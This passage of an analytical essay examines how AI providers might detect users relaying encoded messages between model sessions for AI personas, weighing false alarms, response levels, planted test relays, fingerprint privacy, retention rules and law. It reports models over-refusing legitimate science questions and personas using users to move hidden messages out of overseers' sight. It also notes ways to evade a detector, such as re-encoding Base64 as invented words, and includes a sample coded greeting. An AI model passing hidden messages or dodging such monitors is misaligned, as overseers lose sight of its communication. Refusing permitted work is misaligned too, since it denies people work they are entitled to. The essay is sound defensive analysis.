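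Better definitions can recover some of this loss. After Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it, biology-related interventions fell by about 85% in testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the model's cybersecurity safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still more than Claude Opus 5's.

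A wide margin makes sense when one missed request could help someone build a weapon. The relays on record contain nothing that dangerous, so there is little reason to use one in a relay detector.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

A low average error rate can hide frequent false alarms for a few people. Suppose 5% of conversations contain code or configuration files, and a detector wrongly flags 16% of those but only 0.2% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is about 1%, but someone who has five conversations containing code every day would be wrongly flagged between five and six times a week on average.

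Fable 5's safeguards show the same pattern. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the restriction on using the model for frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a test that counted Fable 5's refusals as wrong answers. The model's overall score fell only to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Biologists would therefore have encountered the safeguards far more often than novelists.

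A relay detector would probably make most of its mistakes on these groups:

| Who | Why the detector flags them | What would help clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | They paste keys, images and configuration files, often into several sessions | File types, failed decoding and nearby code |
| People writing in some scripts | Their text needs invisible characters or breaks into short tokens | Rules for each script, tested on real text |
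| Puzzle makers | They encode readable messages and check that another model can solve them | The rest of the conversation |
| Security researchers | They collect jailbreaks and hidden prompts, and try them on different models | The task they describe, or membership of a verified research programme |
| People changing assistants | They carry a model's notes about them into a new chatbot | The provider's own import instructions in the text |

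Puzzle makers may be the hardest to clear, because their text is a secret message that one model writes and another decodes. People investigating relays also risk being flagged by mistake. Lopez pasted a persona's symbolic message into several models to see how they would interpret it, and a worried parent might do the same with a block of text found on a teenager's screen.

Evidence on refusal errors across languages is mixed. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and on Claude.ai it refused an average of 0.34% of them. The rate for any one language could be much higher, and the test included no smaller languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied languages with little training data and found that models answer some requests they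 should refuse and refuse some they should answer, partly because the boundary between harmful and harmless requests is unclear.

Those studies measure refusals, but the detectors closest to this problem can have larger gaps, as with the filter that wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless Russian requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. A provider should measure false alarms separately for each language and type of content before it trusts an overall rate.

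### Match the response to the cost of a mistake

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of responding to a real case, and *C* the harm of responding to a false one. A response does more good than harm on average if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

At a precision of 7.5%, *B* has to be more than about 12 times *C*. At 0.09%, it has to be more than 1,100 times *C*. Nobody can put exact numbers on *B* and *C*, but the formula shows why a single cutoff won't work for every response. A drastic response needs much stronger evidence than a harmless one, which a weak flag can justify.

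| Response | Harm if the flag is wrong | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Log a count | The statistics are too high | One check with well-measured errors |
| Show the user the decoded text | It spoils a puzzle or displays a password | A program has decoded the block |
| Have the model answer in plain language | A user who needs encoded output doesn't get it | The decoded text is a message to a model |
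| Offer support | The user feels judged or watched | Signs of distress in the user's own words |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation | Different kinds of evidence, and a serious possible harm |
| Suspension | The user loses access to their work and chats | A reviewer has confirmed a serious breach of the rules |

Logging is the gentlest response, but the count is accurate only if the provider knows its detector's error rates precisely. A provider can subtract the false alarms it expects, but if the hypothetical service's provider believes the false positive rate is 1% when it is 1.01%, it would estimate about 12,000 relays a day instead of 1,000.

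Carriers' basic problem is that they can't read what they are passing on. Showing them the decoded text would address this, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes what they do. A decode button would do less harm than automatic decoding, because the text may be a puzzle the user wants to solve, or someone may be looking over their shoulder. The decoded text may be a recruitment pitch for a persona, so the display should make clear that another AI may have written it.

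A model that answers in plain language can still help with ordinary work. It should produce Base64 for a configuration file when asked, but reply to a coded greeting in readable text. The closest evidence for such mild responses comes from Fable 5's fallback system. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than a refusal, which is partly why it could accept so many false alarms.

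It also matters whether users can see the response. Anthropic at first made its restriction on AI development invisible, so the model would have become less effective without users being told. Willison quotes the company's later statement that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and that users would see every such intervention. Anthropic's original reason was that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. That reason is weak for relays, because the user carrying the text is often the person the provider hopes to inform.

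Human review can correct many mistakes before they affect the user, but only if the earlier checks leave few enough cases to review. Suspension needs the strongest evidence. If the hypothetical service suspended everyone who failed both checks, it would wrongly suspend about 12 people for each relay of concern. Even a confirmed relay usually isn't a reason for suspension, because the user may not have broken any rule. If the decoded text asks for help with a crime, the provider can respond as it would to the same request in plain English.

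### Offer support without confirming the belief

Signs of distress are a better reason to offer support than Base64 is, and they are easier to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That share of messages is ten times the base rate assumed for relays. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so 0.07% would be more than 630,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that even these signs are so rare that a detector must either miss some cases or accept false alarms, and that small changes in measurement can greatly change the estimates.

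OpenAI trains its models to respond with empathy and to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs. In its published example, a user says aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model responds by acknowledging the fear, plainly denying that any aircraft can do this, suggesting ways to calm down, and encouraging the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 responded as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a provider will often lack a clear standard for how the model should have responded.

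Outside tests of GPT-5 were less encouraging. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* reports a study in which psychotic content made an inappropriate reply about 26 times more likely in the free version and about 8 times more likely in the paid one. In a role-play test described in eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, the chatbot went along with a clinician who claimed to be "the next Einstein". OpenAI has since replaced the model, so current versions may do better.

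In May 2026 OpenAI began using a model to write short factual notes about serious risks, which later conversations can use for a limited time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors.

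The other measure lets adults choose a person for ChatGPT to alert if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a response in stages, in which ChatGPT first tells the user that it may alert their contact and encourages them to reach out to that person themselves. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a brief notice without any chat text.

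Neither measure covers delusions without any mention of harm. A user who spends every night carrying messages for a persona but never mentions harming anyone would get only the model's reply. The procedure is still a good template because the user is told first, a person checks the case before anyone else learns of it, and the notice reveals very little.

One objection to intervening is that confronting users can reinforce the belief it is meant to correct. Someone who thinks a company is suppressing a conscious AI may take a warning as proof. The doctrine in the Base64 conversation listed an attempt to erase a memory as grounds for action, and a suspended account would fit that description well. Some of what the user believes may also be true. Two models did exchange messages in code, and the provider did notice, so denying everything would be both false and unconvincing.

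But silence leaves the persona's account of events unchallenged. A reply can instead explain the text's content, mention that models readily produce such messages when a conversation leads them to, and ask how the user is doing. It doesn't need to announce that a system has detected secret communication. Nobody seems to have compared these approaches among users who actually carry such text. A plain explanation in the chat is probably less likely than a formal warning to confirm the user's belief, and much easier to take back if the flag was wrong.

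### Plant relays to measure recall

A provider can't measure recall by looking for missed relays in ordinary traffic. In the hypothetical service, the first check misses 100 relays a day among about 99 million unflagged conversations. A reviewer would have to read nearly a million of those conversations, on average, to find one.

The alternative is to create relays and see how many the detector finds. Providers already test other safeguards with artificial conversations. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of users with particular aims and tactics, and another Claude model played those users over many turns. A test for relays could work like this:

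1. Staff write scenarios that vary the encoding, the length of the message, the delay between sessions and the number of accounts. Some include copying errors, and in some the other session runs on another company's model.
2. A person or a simulated user carries real model output between test accounts, so the text contains the mistakes that models actually make.
3. The provider mixes in harmless lookalikes, such as a puzzle, a faulty configuration file and notes from another assistant.
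4. The conversations go through the live detector. Reviewers know that test cases exist but not which ones they are.
5. The provider records which stage caught or missed each relay and when the first flag came, then removes the test cases from its usage statistics.

If the detector finds 270 of 300 planted relays, its measured recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. With only 30 relays in one encoding, the margin for that encoding is about 11 points. A provider therefore needs a few hundred examples of each kind it wants to compare.

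Planted relays measure recall only on the kinds of relay that staff thought of, and people who try to evade the detector will find others. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack their final system about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours, and the testers found one serious weakness. Similar testing would show how easily a carrier could avoid a relay detector, for example by asking a model to turn Base64 into a list of invented words.

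The planted cases also can't establish that the false positive rate is very low, because that requires testing on real harmless traffic. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate below 9 in a million would take about 330,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

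### One message, from flag to decision

Suppose a user pastes this into a new session and adds only "she wanted you to have this":

RG8geW91IHJlbWVtYmVyIG1lPyBSZXBseSBpbiB0aGlzIGNvZGUu

The encoding detector decodes the 52 characters to "Do you remember me? Reply in this code." All 39 bytes are printable and form ordinary English, which rules out a key or an accidental match. The content classifier finds nothing harmful. A fingerprint search then shows that a model produced the same block six minutes earlier, in a session on a different account.

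The provider can now be almost certain that someone relayed the message, but it still doesn't know whether the relay is a concern. The sender could be a persona, a friend's experiment or a character in a game, and the carrier's one remark fits all three. The evidence justifies a response that would do little harm if the worry is misplaced, but it doesn't justify having a person read either conversation.

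The model therefore tells the user what the text says and that it has no record of an earlier meeting. It answers the greeting in ordinary English and offers to explain Base64. If the user says they are writing a game and need a coded reply, the model can write one with its meaning beside it. If they say they haven't slept for days because "she" will die unless the messages get through, the model should focus on their welfare and follow the provider's usual procedure for distress.

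In this case the user replies, "Oh, I thought it would be longer," and asks for a pasta recipe. The provider adds one to its count of relays and leaves both accounts alone.

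## Limit what is linked, stored and read by people

In the last example, the provider could trace the coded greeting to another account only because it had kept a fingerprint of what a model wrote there. Methods that find more relays generally need more of these records, and people can use the records for other purposes.

### What each method has to keep

| Method | Data it needs | What the data could expose |
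|---|---|---|
| Decode one message | The current message, in memory | Nothing later, unless the provider logs the result |
| Match copied text | Fingerprints of model output, with sessions and times | Who received a text that someone can guess or already has |
| Test prose for a hidden message | Session B's full prompt | Everything the user told the model in that session |
| Keep a checklist for each user | Months of marks tied to an account | Suspected projects, beliefs or distress |
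| Cluster requests across accounts | Chat text or embeddings, scores and account numbers | Which people discuss similar subjects, and often what they wrote |
| Match text across companies | Fingerprints that both companies can compare | That someone uses both services, or that two people are in contact |

There are dangers besides a leak. Suppose an official gives the provider the text of a protest leaflet that a model helped write. The provider could use its relay fingerprints to look up which accounts received that text. Fingerprinting offers no protection here, because the official already has the leaflet.

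A published count with random noise added exposes far less, but a provider can't use it to investigate a particular case.

### Short fingerprints are easy to reverse

An attacker can recover short text from its hash by testing guesses. The *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which covers scanning for child sexual abuse material, describes the hash of a known image as "non-reconvertible". That description is reasonable for photographs, because nobody can list every possible photograph, but it is wrong for short text.

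Printable ASCII has only 9,025 two-character strings, so an attacker with the hash of "Hi" can try them all in well under a second. Encoding the text in Base64 before hashing it doesn't help, because the attacker can encode each guess the same way. Longer text is no safer if most of it is predictable. If an attacker expects "My test for … came back positive" and has a list of 5,000 illnesses, they can find the right one in at most 5,000 guesses.

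Overlapping fragments make the attack even easier. Suppose the provider stores a hash of every 20-character fragment of the greeting from the last example, "Do you remember me? Reply in this code." The attacker first guesses the opening, "Do you remember me? ", which is exactly one fragment. The next fragment drops the "D" and adds one new character, so it has only 95 possible forms. The attacker can repeat this step to recover the remaining 19 characters in at most 19 × 95 = 1,805 guesses. Guessing all 19 at once could take about 4 × 10³⁷ guesses.

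MinHash keeps only a sample of the fragments, but this barely protects short messages. The greeting has 20 fragments, and a list of 64 numbers would include numbers from about 19 of them on average. For a 400-character block, which has 381 fragments, the list would include numbers from only about 15%, so the attacker would have to guess across much longer gaps.

Mixing a secret key into every hash stops people without the key from testing guesses, but staff with the key could still do so, as could an intruder who steals it. A court could also order the provider to run a search. Identical texts still produce identical hashes, so anyone who can read the records can see which accounts shared a text, even without knowing what it was.

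Changing the key regularly limits the damage. Suppose the provider starts a new key each week, keeps the previous one for another week, then destroys it. If it checks each pasted block under both keys, it can match any exact copy made within a week of the original, but none made after two weeks. Once a key is destroyed, even the provider can't use the fingerprints made with it.

### What the companies kept in late 2026

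The table gives the rules for personal accounts, from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It also includes the retention period for Claude's incognito chats.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | No fixed limit, and the user can delete them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default |
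| Deleted chats | Erased within 30 days | Scheduled for erasure within 30 days | Erased, except those that people have reviewed |
| Temporary chats | 30 days by default | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | Up to 2 years if flagged, and safety scores up to 7 | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 3 years if reviewed |

All three companies also make exceptions for legal duties.

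Google uses human reviewers to protect users and the public, even when a user has turned off history through the "Keep Activity" setting or chosen a temporary chat. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside service providers, but a chat's text may still identify its writer.

Business customers can get stricter terms, such as zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't store the prompt or the reply after processing a request. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for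 example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after many customers objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's programs look for patterns across sessions and accounts and send any flags to the customer, without requiring an Anthropic employee to read the text. Anthropic planned to make this system broadly available that autumn and gave eligible customers zero retention in the meantime.

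OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI staff would see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer could investigate using its own records and choose whether to share any text. OpenAI now lists this option in its developer documentation, along with a stricter one called Safety Retention. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can give a customer written notice, then withdraw zero retention for particular models and have people review flagged content.

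Neither system covers personal accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. The people most likely to carry messages for a persona therefore have weaker privacy terms than a bank's employees do.

### What these rules put out of reach

Under ordinary zero retention, Anthropic has no earlier session to compare a block of encoded text with, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A provider with the same terms could count encoded messages if it had a classifier to detect them, but it couldn't tell whether another session had produced them.

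Time limits have a similar effect. If someone copies a block from a temporary Gemini chat and pastes it into another chat four days later, the first chat will normally be gone, and flagging the second chat can't recover it.

When customers control the storage, a provider needs their cooperation to find some matches. It might find a relay between two employees of one bank, but finding one between two banks would presumably require comparing records that each bank holds under its own keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team must now also staff the alert queue.

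Some services go further. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes AI chats in hardware designed to keep Meta from reading them. Christakis (2026), who proposed a "Sealed Mode" for chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, regards this as the first mass-market example of the idea. A detector could run inside such hardware, but only if Meta built it in.

### What the law allows

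The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers most chats that providers can link to a person in the EU. Its **purpose limitation** rule requires a provider to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. A provider that stores chats so users can reread them would need to justify searching them for relays. The **data minimisation** rule limits the provider to the data that the purpose requires. If a fingerprint is enough to find a copied block, keeping the whole chat for that search is hard to defend.

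Detecting abuse can be a lawful purpose. Google relies on "legitimate interests" to do this, a legal basis that requires weighing the company's reasons against the interests of its users. This justification is much stronger for detecting fraud than for detecting coded greetings, which are mostly legal.

Article 22 of the GDPR also generally bars **fully automated decisions** that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person must then usually be able to ask for human review. Automatically closing an account that holds years of someone's work might have such an effect, but adding a relay to a count does not. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 and other parts of the GDPR, so a provider should check the wording in force.

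Private messages between people have separate protection. EU rules that let messaging and webmail services scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse lapsed on 3 April 2026. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat kept scanning. A July regulation restored the legal basis until 3 April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

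This regulation concerns only child sexual abuse, so it doesn't permit searching for relays. It also covers only services through which people communicate with one another, which probably excludes an ordinary chat between one person and a model. Two carriers may send each other coded blocks by email, but their email company couldn't use the regulation to search for them.

Its conditions would still suit a relay detector. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, keep false positives as low as possible, and delete data about suspected abuse within 12 months. They must also publish yearly reports that include error rates and user complaints.

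Permanent rules were still unsettled at the start of December. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments wanted companies to be able to search for known abuse images, new abuse material and adults grooming children. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known material and particular users. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that it also insisted on a judge's approval. Nearly 600 scientists had signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

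The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Law360's *Cos. Must Address Growing Chatbot Class Action Risk* explains that California's wiretap law exempts a party to the conversation, because nobody can eavesdrop on their own conversation. This exemption helps a provider that checks its own model's chats more than an outside contractor that reads them. The federal Stored Communications Act generally stops the services it covers from disclosing the contents of messages, but allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. It is less clear how the Act applies to chatbots. Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which is why OpenAI keeps flagged images even under zero retention, but providers have no comparable duty to report relays.

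### The case for leaving chats alone

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and beliefs that they hide from everyone else. They may stop confiding if they expect someone to read those chats, and a user frightened by a persona may never mention it to a model that could help.

Two orders in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, neither based on suspicion of the users affected, show how little control users have over stored chats. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase. In January 2026, another judge upheld a separate order to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, according to *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*.

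VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the preservation order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or developers with zero retention. OpenAI's chief executive responded to the order by calling for "AI privilege", similar to the confidentiality between a patient and doctor or a client and lawyer. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025.

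Removing names from chats would do little to protect many of the users in Lopez's survey. They posted their personas' manifestos on Reddit, so anyone who found the same text in a de-identified chat could search for it and find the Reddit account.

It is less certain that people would stop confiding in chatbots. *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted* is by someone who reads privacy policies closely, knows what Anthropic receives, and still tells Claude things they wouldn't say aloud. But Christakis studied five providers and found that users typically can't tell who may access their conversations, so continuing to talk doesn't show that they accept being watched.

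### The case for looking

Companies already scan chats for abuse, and a provider that sees a danger and does nothing may share the blame for what follows. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed an educational assistant and five students at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence but hadn't told the police.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that company leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. It wants damages and a court order that changes how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

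The case is strong evidence that a missed report can matter, but it does little to support more scanning, because OpenAI's existing system had found the conversations eight months earlier. The dispute is about who decided what to do next, and on what grounds.

The Tumbler Ridge case also shows what can happen to chats that a company keeps. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI then went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). By 5 December, a California judge had ordered the conversations made public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

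A threat of violence can justify reading a chat and identifying its writer. Coded text can't, unless it decodes to such a threat.

### Build the limits into the detector

A provider can reveal a little more at each stage, and only when the previous stage gives it a reason:

| Stage | Who sees what | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | A program reads the current message | An addition to a count |
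| Match | A program compares keyed fingerprints of long blocks | Two random session numbers, for two weeks |
| Assess | A model reads the decoded block and session B's reply | A category, such as "threat" or "harmless greeting" |
| Review | A trained person reads the block and the nearby messages, without the account name | The decision and the reasons for it |
| Identify | A separate team links the session to an account | A record of who asked, who approved and why |

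Most relays should go no further than the second stage. The model can still answer a coded greeting in plain language, because that requires only the current message.

The program should hold decoded text only in memory and erase it once the content classifier has checked it, because decoded text can be more sensitive than the block it came from. For example, a technical log can contain an encoded password. If the classifier finds a serious threat, the provider can keep the original block and decode it again for the reviewer.

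**The person who judges a message shouldn't be able to look up its writer on their own.** In an emergency, one senior employee could approve the lookup immediately and have someone else check it the next day. The rules should name who can contact the police, and the record should include any disagreement. If British Columbia's allegation is true, such a record would show who overruled the safety team and why.

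**The company should allow outside audits.** An auditor can learn a lot without reading private chats, by examining the access log, the number of accounts identified and the results from planted relays. The log must be one that staff can't edit, like the one Anthropic describes. Auditors who need to read real chats should see a small sample under the same restrictions as the company's reviewers.

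**Telling users.** The privacy notice should say plainly that the company compares coded text across sessions. If a person reads someone's chat, the company should tell that user afterwards and offer a way to complain, unless telling them would put someone in danger. Some carriers will use this information to avoid detection, but that matters little when most of what they carry is harmless.

**The provider should keep records only briefly.** Two weeks is enough to match a conversation in which the carrier pastes each reply within minutes. It will miss someone who saves a persona's description in June and pastes it into a new chat in August. Catching that person would require keeping fingerprints of everyone's replies all summer, which is hard to justify for a text that is probably harmless. A court could still order the provider to stop deleting fingerprints, but the provider would have only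 two weeks of old ones to hand over when the order arrived.
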